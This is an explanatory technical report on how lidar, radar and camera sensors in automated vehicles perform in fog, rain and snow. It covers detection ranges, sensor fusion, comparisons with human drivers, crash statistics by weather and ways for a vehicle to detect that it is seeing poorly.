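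Tests of older lidars agree fairly well with this formula. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) tested four Velodyne and Ibeo models in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. A person moved half-metre-square panels along the chamber to find the farthest point at which each lidar detected them. When the visual range was below 40 metres, even a panel that reflected 90% of the light disappeared well before 25 metres. Velodyne specified a clear-air range of 120 metres for a similarly reflective target. With that range and a visual range of 40 metres, the formula predicts about 22 metres.

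Real objects would often be harder to detect than the panels, which faced the lidars squarely and were wet. Bijelic and colleagues think this made the panels' echoes stronger. Using several echoes per pulse and adjusting the noise threshold extended the range by only a few metres. On automatic settings, the lidars ran at about laser power level 5 of 7, possibly because the software lowered the power in response to strong echoes from nearby fog. These models are old, but newer ones are subject to the same exponential loss.

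### False returns from droplets and flakes

Fog also produces echoes. Droplets a few metres away scatter light back through very little fog, so this light can be stronger than the echo from a car farther off. In the Ingolstadt fog, the lidar recorded a ring of points around itself but only about 2,000 points on the ground ahead, compared with 14,000 in dry air. Rain reduced the number to about 8,000, partly because puddles deflected the beams. Sezgin and colleagues found that the lidar recorded noticeably less of the car even in light rain.

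Snowflakes are much larger than fog droplets and farther apart, so they tend to appear in lidar data as separate points. A common filter deletes points that have few neighbours, because a snowflake usually reflects only one beam, while a car reflects many adjacent ones. But the beams spread apart with distance, so the points on a faraway pedestrian are also sparse, and a strict filter may delete them.

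Another way to reduce false returns is to use the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest. Many lidars can report either. In fog, the last echo is more likely to come from a solid object, because light from the droplets in front of the object arrives earlier. Bijelic and colleagues found that last returns matched the clear-air scene better than strongest returns did, but the choice barely changed the distance at which the lidars could detect the bright panel. The method fails if the object's echo is too weak for the lidar to register, because the last echo then comes from the fog.

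In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often lidars lose an object in this way. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar and used a fog machine to put a patch of fog in between. For each beam aimed at a car, they ranked the peaks in the returning light.

| Share of the clear-air echo remaining | Object gave the strongest peak | Object was among the three strongest peaks |
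|---|---|---|
| 40–70% | 26.4% of beams | 65.8% of beams |
| Under 40% | 11.6% of beams | 34.9% of beams |

A 60% loss of the echo is not extreme, since uniform fog with a visual range of 100 metres takes that much from an object 15 metres away. The larger problem was probably the amount of light that the fog patch itself sent back. The lidar might still detect the car despite losing it in nearly nine beams out of ten. At 15 metres, several thousand of its beams would hit a car, so hundreds of correct points would remain among the false ones. At 60 metres, only about a sixteenth as many beams would hit it.

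### Getting more out of weak echoes

A lidar normally keeps only a few peaks from each pulse and throws away the rest of the signal. In *Lidar Waveforms are Worth 40x128x33 Words*, Scheuble, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) used a MicroVision lidar of a kind built for production cars to record the full waveform, which shows how much light returned at each moment. A neural network then compared the waveforms of neighbouring beams. A faint bump in one beam could be noise, but it is more likely to be a surface if it continues across several beams.

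The researchers tested the network in a weather chamber, in fog with visual ranges of 50 and 80 metres. They defined maximum range as the farthest distance at which a method recovered half of the points with weak echoes. In fog, conventional processing reached 28.8 metres and the network reached 56.7 metres, although the only fog in its training data was simulated. In clear air, conventional processing reached 43.4 metres and the network reached 65.3 metres.

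The near doubling in fog is the largest recent improvement in these lidar tests, but it comes from just 13 recordings of a motionless scene. Comparing the two methods in the same fog is also more reliable than comparing fog with clear air, because Scheuble and colleagues counted an echo as weak if it barely rose above the noise in that recording. An object with a strong echo in clear air could therefore count as weak in fog. The network could not recover distant patches of ground that returned no measurable light. The lidar in this experiment could send out full waveforms only about once every two seconds, and lidars like it do not yet have enough computing power on board to run the network.

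Scheuble and colleagues also ran three commercial lidars in the chamber. Fog raised the average error of the reported points from 7.1 to 12.6 centimetres for Aeva's Aeries II, from 6.7 to 16.6 for Luminar's Iris, and from 3.5 to 10.3 for a more expensive Velodyne. These averages include only the points that a lidar reports, so they can make a lidar that reports few points look more accurate than it is. The Aeva suppressed most false returns from the fog but lost much of the scene. The Luminar and the Velodyne reported a great many false points.

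### 905 or 1550 nanometres

Lidar makers choose mainly between wavelengths of 905 and 1550 nanometres. The eye focuses 905-nanometre light onto the retina, so safety rules strictly limit the power of these lasers. At 1550 nanometres, the front of the eye absorbs most of the light before it reaches the retina, so the rules allow much stronger pulses. Lasers and detectors for 1550 nanometres cost more.

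In thick fog, wavelength seems to make little difference, because most droplets are larger than either wavelength. In a laboratory study by Ijaz and others, cited by Bijelic and colleagues, losses did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres. The test chamber was very small, however, and the tests stopped just short of 1550 nanometres. The advantage of 1550 nanometres in fog therefore comes mostly from the extra power, and in the earlier example ten times the power extended the range only from 48 metres to 72. The Luminar lidar that reported so many false points in fog works at 1550 nanometres. Water also absorbs 1550-nanometre light more strongly, so wet surfaces and snow return less of it.

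Sunlight affects lidar much less than it affects cameras. Scheuble and colleagues compared waveforms recorded under weak, medium and strong sunlight and found that more sun raised the background noise evenly, without distorting the signal, so faint echoes become harder to detect but strong ones remain. The lidar's own light can also cause glare. Traffic signs reflect so much of it that some spills onto neighbouring pixels and produces false points around the sign.

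### Why radar gets through fog

Fog barely weakens radar waves because its droplets are much smaller than the wavelength. Scattering by such small particles grows with the sixth power of their diameter, so a droplet a tenth as wide scatters only a millionth as much. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites measurements in which fog and dust had little or no effect on radar.

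Raindrops weaken radar more because they are millimetres wide, close to the radar's wavelength. Zhang and colleagues put the loss for a 77-gigahertz car radar at about 10 decibels per kilometre in rain and 6 in snow. The round trip to a car 100 metres away is 0.2 kilometres, so the signal loses 2 decibels in that rain, which leaves 63% of the clear-air echo, compared with 76% in that snow. A lidar keeps only 0.25% at the same distance in the fog bank.

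In the Ingolstadt tests, the radar returned many points from the approaching car in every condition. It returned slightly fewer in light rain and fog than in dry air, and fewest in heavy rain. Sezgin and colleagues suspect that water had collected on the radome, the cover in front of the antenna. Raindrops also caused false returns up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. Radar's speed measurements help software separate a moving car from falling drops, but this becomes harder if the car slows to roughly the speed of the drops.

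Liquid water disturbs radar more than ice does. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* reports that a film of water on the sensor can focus the waves in unwanted directions, while a layer of ice has no impact. It also reports that the effect of falling snow depends on how much water the snow contains. Wet snow or slush on a radome (the cover over the radar antenna) is therefore probably worse than dry snow, and a heated radome needs to shed the meltwater as well as melt the snow.

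### Why radar struggles to identify what it detects

Radar's picture is coarse because its beam spreads by an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of 4 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, the angle is 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. At 100 metres, that beam is 4 metres wide, wider than a motorway lane. The lidar that Ikeda and colleagues used has beams a tenth of a degree apart, which puts them about 17 centimetres apart at that distance.

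Radar measures distance far more finely than direction. The radar in Ingolstadt could separate objects whose distances from it differed by 10 centimetres. Radar also separates objects by speed, so a moving car stands out from its surroundings. The stopped lorry in the opening example is harder to pick out because it is stationary, like the road, the barriers and any bridge overhead, and a wide beam may cover several of these at once. Ordinary radar might well pick up an echo from the lorry without showing whether the lane is blocked.

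Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, combines many antennas to measure angles more precisely. Besides distance, direction and speed, it measures height, which makes it easier to tell a lorry from a bridge. Conventional processing still reduces each object to a few points, especially pedestrians and cyclists. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) keeps much more of the radar signal and uses a neural network to find road users in it. On the K-Radar recordings, it scored 6.5% better than current radar-only methods, and it beat several lidar methods in bad weather. It is not yet ready for use on the road. Preparing a single frame took 1.1 seconds with unoptimised code, and a vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 31 metres in that time.

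Radar can also help a vehicle work out where it is, for example when snow covers the lane markings. *4DRaL* (2026) tested this, though not in snow, by matching sensor readings taken at night and in rain to a reference set recorded in daytime. In moderate rain, the best match was the right place 93.7% of the time for lidar and 90.1% for 4D radar. In heavy rain, the figures were 87.7% for lidar and 88.1% for radar. The difference in heavy rain is too small to matter much, but radar's accuracy hardly changed as the rain got heavier.

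### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the vehicle. Radar can detect an object ahead in fog, lidar can measure its shape once it is close enough, and a camera can recognise what it is. Waymo's vehicles carry all three. Fusion works best when the sensors fail in different conditions, so combining a camera with lidar helps less than combining either with radar, because cameras and lidar both depend on light.

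Simulations illustrate this. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tested systems in which several vehicles share their sensor data. It measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a system finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. A system that combined lidar with cameras scored only 33 in fog because the fog scattered light back to the lidar. Replacing the lidar with radar, and using the radar's speed measurements to guide the network, raised the score to as much as 65. Panwar and colleagues also found that adding radar to cameras and lidar improved results at every density of fog. However, they assumed that fog has no effect on radar, so their result shows only that a network can make good use of a radar that still works.

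Adding a sensor does not always improve results. Park and colleagues added a camera to two existing systems that combine lidar with 4D radar. The camera improved results in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made them worse, because the network treated snow and water on the lens as part of the scene. They then trained the network to estimate how reliable each part of the picture was. During training, it learned this by checking whether the camera's data agreed with the lidar and radar data for the same spot. The system reduced the influence of unreliable parts to as little as a fifth. With this change, adding the camera raised average precision by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone.

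These real recordings are stronger evidence than the simulations, but they cover only part of the problem. On K-Radar, Park and colleagues scored detection only for ordinary cars up to 72 metres ahead. An alert driver needs about 70 metres to stop from 80 km/h on dry asphalt, so the scores are little help in judging whether a vehicle could stop in time at motorway speeds or on snow. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also points out that many studies train and test their systems on the same types of weather, so a good score does not show how a system would cope with weather it has never encountered.

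Most recent progress has come from software that makes better use of weak or partly blocked signals. It has recovered lidar echoes that older processing discarded, found more detail in radar data and limited the problems caused by a dirty camera. It cannot recover light that never reaches the sensor. Tests of lidar in fog also remain small and short-range.

The measurements below come from different sensors and test set-ups, so they are not a ranking. A dash means the test did not measure that sensor.

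| Condition and test | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility about 8 m (Sezgin and colleagues) | By day, confidence close to dry-weather level only at short distances | Ground points down from 14,000 to 2,000 | Slightly fewer points from the car |
| Fog, visual range under 40 m (Bijelic and colleagues) | — | Bright panel detected at well under 25 m | — |
| Fog, visual range 50 and 80 m (Scheuble and colleagues) | — | Weak echoes recovered to 28.8 m, or 56.7 m with a neural network | — |
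| Rain, 16 and 98 mm/h (Sezgin and colleagues) | Picture less sharp, even in light rain | Ground points down from 14,000 to 8,000 | False returns up to 5 m away in light rain, 11 m in heavy rain |
| Heavy rain, recognising a place (*4DRaL*) | — | 87.7% correct | 88.1% correct |
| Mixed weather, including snow (Park and colleagues) | View fully blocked in 9 of 58 sequences, partly in 28 | — | — |
| Strong sunlight (Scheuble and colleagues) | — | More background noise, signal not distorted | — |

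## Whether machines see better than people in bad weather

Researchers have rarely compared drivers and sensors fairly, which would mean testing both on the same object, in the same fog, at the same time of day. Most test one or two sensors in a hall about 30 metres long, which is too short to show whether a system can detect a pedestrian at 60 metres.

### What the tests measured

The best figures for how far people can see in fog are estimates. White and Jeffery estimated that drivers in daytime fog can see the outlines of vehicles and pedestrians out to about the meteorological visual range, but they derived this from contrast theory and did not test drivers. *Laser and LIDAR in a System for Visibility Distance Estimation* compared human observers with laser and lidar instruments in the same laboratory fog. The results were in the same range, except for observers with eye diseases. This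 supports using instruments to estimate what people can see, but it doesn't give the distance at which a person notices a pedestrian.

Camera tests often report accuracy instead of distance. In *Analysis of the Influence of Foggy Weather Environment on the Detection Effect*, a detector's accuracy fell once visibility dropped below 800 metres, and was about 65 to 73% in moderate fog. The detector did worst on black cars and best on red ones. The paper attributes this to the longer wavelength of red light, but that explanation is doubtful because fog droplets scatter all visible colours about equally.

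Duthon, Edelstein and colleagues (2022), in *Quadsight® Vision System in Adverse Weather*, tested a commercial system that combines ordinary and thermal cameras. They placed a car and a pedestrian 10, 17 and 25 metres away, by day and by night. The system performed well in fog unless it was very dense. Two of the paper's four authors work for the system's manufacturer.

Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, tested thermal cameras alone at 10 to 25 metres. With the two narrowest lenses, software detected a pedestrian in at least 90% of pictures once the visual range reached 13 or 14 metres. For a parked electric car, which was close to the temperature of its surroundings, it reached 90% only at a visual range of 21 to 31 metres. With the widest lens, it never reached 90% for either.

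Whether lidar detects an object in fog depends heavily on how much light the object reflects. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) filled a chamber with fog and recorded when each part of a target appeared to the lidar as the fog cleared. At a visual range of 80 metres, the lidar detected the upper body of a dummy pedestrian 20 metres away but not the darker lower part. On a car, the number plate appeared first, and the tyres and windows were among the last parts to appear. Their model, fitted to these data, suggests that the darkest surfaces, at 25 metres, appear only once the visual range reaches about 135 metres, though its average error for such surfaces was more than 20 metres.

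Two other lidars, both Ibeo models, did better in the same chamber. Bijelic and colleagues found that when the visual range was at least 36 metres, both detected every object in a scene that included a car and mannequins of a man, a woman and a child.

The longest detection distances come from a test track run by Seoul National University. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) describes tests in which a car with two roof-mounted lidars drove towards a stationary car in heavy fog. Software first detected the stationary car at 27 to 47 metres. The official visibility during one of these drives was 20 to 35 metres, so the lidars may have detected the car from farther away than a person could have seen its outline. The number plate and rear reflectors, which send light straight back to its source, probably helped. The distance at first detection also overstates how far away the software can detect a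 car reliably, because it can detect a car in one frame and lose it in the next.

Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, show how much reflectors help lidar detect objects. They drove past square panels 60 centimetres wide on a road with artificial fog and rain. In thick fog and in intense rain, panels covered in the reflective film used for road signs kept at least 74% of their clear-weather lidar points. The lidar failed to detect bare aluminium and steel panels at 20 to 30 metres.

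Radar and lidar have been tested on the same pedestrian dummy in the same fog, but only in extremely thick fog. In *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) placed the dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres, with visual ranges of about 6 and 20 metres. Fog impaired the lidar far more than the radar. However, they counted one recurring radar point as a detection but required ten points for lidar. One point may be enough to show that an object is present, but not to identify it as a person.

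The table compares these results with the three visual ranges that matter most on a road. A dash means none of these tests reported a detection distance for the combination. "At least" means the sensor's range extended beyond the test area.

| Observer or sensor | Object | Visual range 50 m | Visual range 100 m | Visual range 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Car | — | — | — |
| Person | Pedestrian | — | — | — |
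| Ordinary and thermal cameras together (Duthon and colleagues) | Car or pedestrian | At least 25 m | — | — |
| Thermal camera, narrow lens (Rivera Velázquez and colleagues) | Car or pedestrian | At least 25 m | At least 25 m | — |
| Lidar | Car | 27–47 m, in thicker fog of about 20–35 m (Lee) | — | — |
| Lidar | Pedestrian | Every mannequin in a 30 m chamber (Bijelic and colleagues) | Upper body only at 20 m, in fog of 80 m (Li and colleagues) | — |
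| Radar | Car | — | — | — |
| Radar | Pedestrian | — | — | — |

Simulation could fill some of the gaps for cameras. In *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, Segonne and Duthon (2023) filmed 100 differently dressed pedestrians. A detector's scores in artificial fog differed by less than 10% from its scores on clear pictures to which they had added fog using Koschmieder's law. The scene was only 18 metres long, though, so the agreement may not hold at 100 metres.

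### What the formulas suggest

Until someone makes the missing measurements, the formulas for contrast and for lidar echoes give a rough comparison. In clear air, the lidar in this table can detect a surface at 200 metres if it reflects 80% of the light, and at about 71 metres if it reflects only 10%. The 200-metre figure is the specification of the model that Li and colleagues tested. For radar, the table gives the share of the echo that survives the fog, calculated with the standard formula that Weihmayr and colleagues start from.

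| Calculated for daytime fog | Visual range 50 m | Visual range 100 m | Visual range 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, black object | 50 m | 100 m | 200 m |
| Person, coat 30% darker than the background | 30 m | 60 m | 120 m |
| Lidar, light surface | 31 m | 48 m | 70 m |
| Lidar, dark surface | 21 m | 29 m | 39 m |
| Radar, share of echo left from an object 100 m away | 92% | 97% | 99% |

In daytime fog, a person can probably see most objects from farther away than a lidar can detect them, and the person's advantage grows as the fog thins. Dark clothing increases the difference, because a black coat stands out to the eye against bright fog but reflects very little light back to a lidar.

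At night, the person's advantage largely disappears. In the night fog described earlier, drivers can see an unlit outline from only about 50 metres away. This fog has a visual range of roughly 120 metres by White and Jeffery's formulas, and the same lidar would detect a light surface in it at about 53 metres. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness doesn't shorten its range.

Fog reduces contrast for a camera as it does for the eye, so a camera has no obvious advantage in range over an alert person by day. Only radar could plausibly detect a stopped lorry at 200 metres in fog that hides it from people at 100. But ordinary radar often can't tell whether a stationary echo comes from a lorry in the lane or a bridge above it. There is therefore good evidence that radar can pick up echoes in fog from farther away than people can see, but much weaker evidence that a self-driving vehicle can tell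 from farther away than a person whether to brake.

There is even less evidence for comparing drivers with sensors in snow and glare, because none of these tests put both in front of the same pedestrian in falling snow or against a low sun.

### Recognising what is half hidden

A driver who sees one red corner of a snow-covered sign can often work out that it is a stop sign. Drivers also find the lane by following the tyre tracks of earlier vehicles. According to SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*, Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that partly snow-covered signs and lane markings could be hard for robotaxis to understand unless developers had specifically trained the vehicles to recognise them.

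In an experiment by Rivera Velázquez and colleagues, people and software worked from the same thermal recordings, which helps separate recognition from sensing. Five people watched the recordings and noted when they could see the pedestrian and the car. The table gives the visual range at which each became recognisable. Lower numbers are better because they mean recognition in poorer visibility.

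| Object and lens | People | Software (90% of pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 18° lens | 14.9 m | 13 m |
| Pedestrian, 30° lens | 14.3 m | 14 m |
| Car, 18° lens | 15.5 m | 31 m |
| Car, 30° lens | 14.8 m | 21 m |

The software did as well as people with the pedestrian but needed much thinner fog to recognise the car. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, which had trained on ordinary photographs and never on thermal ones. It also had to find the car in nine pictures out of ten, while people only had to notice it. Even so, the result supports Koopman's point that recognition depends on training, because the pictures contained the information needed to find the car.

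Bad weather is rare in the images that developers use for training. According to Segonne and Duthon, only one of four major driving datasets, BDD100k, contained any foggy images, and they made up 0.18% of it. Companies with their own fleets can gather more bad-weather data. SlashGear reports that Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow before the winter of 2025–26 and that it also uses simulation.

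A vehicle with a detailed map of every permanent stop sign and lane line doesn't need to recognise them under snow. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich makes a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021), that a map lets the system concentrate on whatever doesn't match it. But a map made in summer doesn't show where traffic drives once snow has narrowed the road. If other drivers are following tracks that straddle two lanes, a vehicle that keeps to its mapped lane may be in the way.

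A vehicle can avoid an object without recognising it. The system that Duthon and colleagues tested compares the views from two cameras to measure the distance to an object, even one that its software can't classify. This is enough to stop for a fallen load, but not to understand a half-covered sign. There is little published evidence on how often current driving software reads such signs correctly. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University said that learned systems could not reason about situations they had never encountered. AI models have improved greatly since then, so his claim may now be too strong, but that general improvement doesn't show how well they drive in snow.

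### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that roads are designed for people, who drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), which strongly criticizes this position, quotes his argument that extra sensors make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" It also quotes his claim that lidar works poorly in snow, rain and dust because they scatter its light.

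Weinberger told IEEE Spectrum that cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to fit them to every car it sells and use those cars to collect training data. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in 2021 that the camera-only system now significantly outperformed the earlier one with radar. He was comparing it with the radar Tesla had at the time, and he was not referring specifically to fog.

People drive by eyesight, so if cameras and software can match an attentive driver, a car can drive as well as that driver without lidar. But neither a person with good eyesight nor a camera can see a pedestrian 100 metres away in fog with a visual range of 50 metres. By this argument, a camera-only car in fog should drive at the speed of a careful human.

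Musk is right that precipitation scatters lidar's light, but it also scatters light on its way to a camera, so this is a weak reason to prefer cameras and no reason to reject radar. In a 2021 message published by Electrek, Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Imaging radars have since become common on automated vehicles, and each Waymo car has six.

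When two sensors disagree about a distance, software can combine their readings, giving more weight to the more accurate one. Suppose a camera puts a car at 60 metres, with a typical error of 10 metres, and a radar puts it at 52 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each reading by one divided by the square of its error, so the radar counts a hundred times as much as the camera. The result is 52.1 metres, with a typical error slightly below the radar's 1 metre.

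Disagreements about whether an object exists are harder to settle. If the radar detects an echo and the camera shows an empty road, averaging doesn't help, because the vehicle has to either brake or carry on. The right choice depends on whether the camera would show an object if one were there. In fog with a visual range of 100 metres, the camera would show nothing at 150 metres even if a lorry stood there, so the empty picture is no reason to ignore an echo from that distance. If the echo comes from 20 metres away, the empty picture is strong evidence that the radar has picked up something harmless, such as a metal drain cover. The vehicle can use this reasoning only if it has a good estimate of how far its camera can see at that moment.

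Musk's concern is therefore reasonable for a system that combines its sensors badly. Park and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, illustrate this, although in that case the camera caused the trouble.

### The case for several sensors

Waymo argues in *A fog blog* that each sensor makes up for the others' weaknesses, with radar compensating for the cameras in fog. The company says its cars can see as far as three football fields, about 270 metres, but does not say how far they can see in fog.

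*Robust Multimodal Vehicle Detection in Foggy Weather Using Complementary Lidar* (Qian, 2021) shows a foggy scene in which a lidar-only version of the system missed the farthest vehicles and a radar-only version reported vehicles that weren't there. The version that combined lidar and radar detected the vehicles correctly. We can't tell how often this happens from one scene chosen for a figure, but both errors are expected from the physics.

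According to Pollefeys, using several sensors helps because three different ones are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If a camera, a lidar and a radar each missed one object in a hundred, and their misses were unrelated, all three would miss only one object in a million.

In fog, however, the camera and lidar tend to miss the same objects. If the fog hides everything beyond 60 metres from both, only the radar can detect objects past that distance, and the vehicle misses one in a hundred of them, ten thousand times as many as when all three sensors work. The benefit of several sensors in fog thus comes mostly from radar, and depends on how well the radar can identify a stationary object. Lidar is more useful at night in clear air, or when the sun dazzles the camera.

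On balance, the physics supports adding radar to cameras, provided the software accounts for each sensor's limits. The case for adding lidar is weaker in fog than in other conditions.

The operating record does not settle whether machines see better than people in bad weather. In 2025, according to Electrek, Tesla's robotaxi terms warned that the service might be limited or unavailable in bad weather, and some passengers had their rides cut short because of rain. Musk claimed that Waymo's cars stop working in any heavy precipitation, and Electrek responded with a video of one driving itself in heavy rain. The video disproves the claim but does not show how safely the cars usually drive in such rain. US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver assistance over crashes in poor visibility, but calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven in the same conditions.

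### Crash rates by weather

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most similar situations, vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven vehicles, but at dawn and dusk their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high.

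This might mean that low sun or changing light confuses the sensors, or only that the automated vehicles did an unusually large share of their driving at those hours. The study had no figures for miles driven, so it couldn't rule out the second explanation. Both the vehicles and their software have also changed a great deal since then.

In the newest figures, which Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. This figure combines all weather. It is strong evidence about the conditions the cars drive in most, which until recently were mainly those of warm cities such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

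If a company suspends its service in storms, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous hours, while human drivers' crashes in those hours may still count in the comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in storms, and drive 5% of their miles in storms. Their average would be 4.4. An equally safe robotaxi fleet that never drove in storms would have a rate of 4 and would appear 9% safer. With numbers like these, suspending service can't explain a difference as large as 82%.

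The overall figure could still hide poor performance in storms. Suppose the fleet has 0.72 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather, 82% below the rate for human drivers. In storms it has 24, twice the human rate. If only 0.5% of its miles are in storms, its average would be 0.84 crashes per million miles, still 81% below the human average.

A breakdown by weather would solve this only if it covered enough miles. If 0.1% of Waymo's driving took place in low visibility, that would be 270,000 miles. At their ordinary rate, the human drivers in the example would have about one injury crash over that distance, so a fleet could easily have none by luck. The breakdown would also have to record how severe the weather was, because a fleet that drives in light fog but parks in thick fog faces easier conditions than drivers who keep going.

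Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of California's records of disengagements, the occasions when a test vehicle stopped driving itself or its human driver took over. Worsening weather was the most frequent external cause. The records predate the current fleets and don't count crashes, but they include situations that crash statistics miss because a person took over in time.

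## How a vehicle can tell that it no longer sees well

When fog pushes a lorry's confidence score below an object detector's threshold, the detector gives the same output as it would for an empty lane. Software that set the vehicle's speed from that output alone would hold 100 km/h in both cases. To slow down for fog, the vehicle needs a separate estimate of how far away it could detect a lorry.

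Lidar helps somewhat because it normally also detects the road surface. Echoes from the asphalt 60 metres ahead show that the light travelled there and back, so a lorry at 50 metres would very likely have produced an echo too. If no echoes arrive from beyond 20 metres, the software should treat the road past that point as unknown rather than empty. Echoes can also be missing in clear air, because wet asphalt deflects the beams away from the sensor.

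Ordinary fault checks don't detect that a vehicle sees poorly in fog, because its camera is working and correctly records a grey scene. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the car industry's ISO 26262 standard covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system working as designed. Developers who follow ISO 21448 have to reduce the risk from both the hazardous situations they know about and those they haven't yet discovered. Fog is a known hazard, but a particular mixture of low sun, road spray and a dirty lens may not be.

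Engineers can choose from several methods of degradation detection, and each fails in its own way.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens check | Camera picture | Blocked or saturated areas | Misses a thin film; confuses plain fog or snow with a blocked lens |
| Contrast | Picture, plus distances to objects in it | Extinction coefficient | Worn markings, darkness |
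| Lidar scatter | Laser light returned by the air | Extinction coefficient | Thin or patchy fog |
| Landmarks | Map, position, detected objects | Distance at which known objects appear | Traffic hides them; wrong position |
| Sensor disagreement | Objects detected by different sensors | Objects that one sensor has lost | Sensors fail together; empty road |
| Model disagreement | One picture, several detectors | Spread of confidence scores | All detectors miss the object |
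| Outside weather data | Weather stations, weather radar, other vehicles | Expected visibility along the route | Reading is old or from elsewhere |

### Checking the lens

Software can find a blocked patch of lens by looking for parts of the picture that stay the same while the vehicle moves. Saturation from glare is easier to find, because the affected pixels are all at their maximum value. Their position matters more than their number, so the check has to concentrate on the part of the picture that contains the road ahead. In a camera with 1,920 by 1,200 pixels and a 50-degree view, a lorry 100 metres away fills about 0.2% of the picture. A patch of glare that small could hide the lorry, and an alarm based on the total share of saturated pixels would probably not go off.

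The vehicle can also try to clear the view. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that a vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers can deal with general rain, headlamps with darkness, and a change of exposure with some bright light. If contrast recovers after the wipers pass, the trouble was on the glass; otherwise, it is more likely in the air.

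This test fails when condensation forms inside a camera's housing, where no wiper can reach it. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, condensation forms in Tesla's cameras in cold or humid weather, and the system sometimes doesn't detect it. Electrek gives no figures for how often. Tesla has been adding checks of this kind. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025) list a new alert for residue build-up.

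### Measuring the fog

A camera can measure fog if the picture contains two similar objects at known distances, such as two lane markings. Fog shrinks the difference in brightness between a marking and the asphalt by the factor exp(−s·d). If the difference is D₁ at distance d₁ and D₂ at distance d₂, then

s = ln(D₁/D₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the difference is 50 brightness levels at 20 metres and 20 levels at 50 metres, s is about 0.031 per metre and the visual range is 98 metres. The formula assumes that the two markings would look the same up close. If wear on the nearer marking reduced the difference there to 40 levels, the result would be 130 metres, which is too optimistic. Wear on the farther marking would make the formula underestimate the range, which is safer. Averaging over many markings helps, but not when snow covers them all. At night the formula needs correcting, because the headlamps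 light the markings unevenly and also light up the fog.

Lidar can measure fog from the light that the droplets send back, even when there are no objects in view. The signal from droplets at distance r is proportional to exp(−2s·r)/r². Multiplying it by r² leaves only the exponential, and how quickly that falls with distance gives s. In the fog bank of the opening example, the corrected signal drops by 45% between 5 and 15 metres from the lidar. In fog twice as thick, it drops by 70%. In the thinnest fog, with a visual range of 1,000 metres, it drops by only 6%, which noise could easily hide.

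This works in the dark, but it requires the full waveform, which most lidars discard. It also measures only the air close to the vehicle, so a thicker patch 80 metres ahead would not affect the result.

Waymo measures fog with the sensors its cars already carry. According to Waymo's *What’s in the forecast*, the company compared data from these sensors with readings from dedicated visibility sensors to develop a measure of meteorological visibility, which the cars calculate as they drive. The cars also use raindrops on their windows to classify the weather, and can distinguish fog from rain and estimate how heavy either is. Waymo has not published the measure's accuracy or explained how it affects a car's speed.

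Even if a vehicle measured visual range perfectly, it would still have to work out the range of its sensors, which can be much shorter. By the formulas in the previous section, if visual range were 100 metres and a vehicle assumed its lidar reached that far, it would overestimate the lidar's range by a factor of two or three.

### Known objects and outside reports

A vehicle can use landmarks to measure its detection range directly. Suppose it has a map of every road sign and its camera usually detects them from 150 metres. If it detects three signs in a row only at 70 metres, the camera's range has probably fallen by about half, whether because of fog, glare or dirt. One late sign is weak evidence, because a lorry may have been in the way. On a road with a sign every 500 metres, a vehicle at 100 km/h passes one every 18 seconds, so it can drive far into a fog bank before it has another sign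 to check against.

Signs are also unusually easy to detect. In the road tests by Kim, Park and Kim described earlier, lidar detected panels covered in sign film much better than bare metal ones. A vehicle that used signs to check how well it sees would overestimate how far away it could detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. Tree trunks and unpainted posts would make better test objects.

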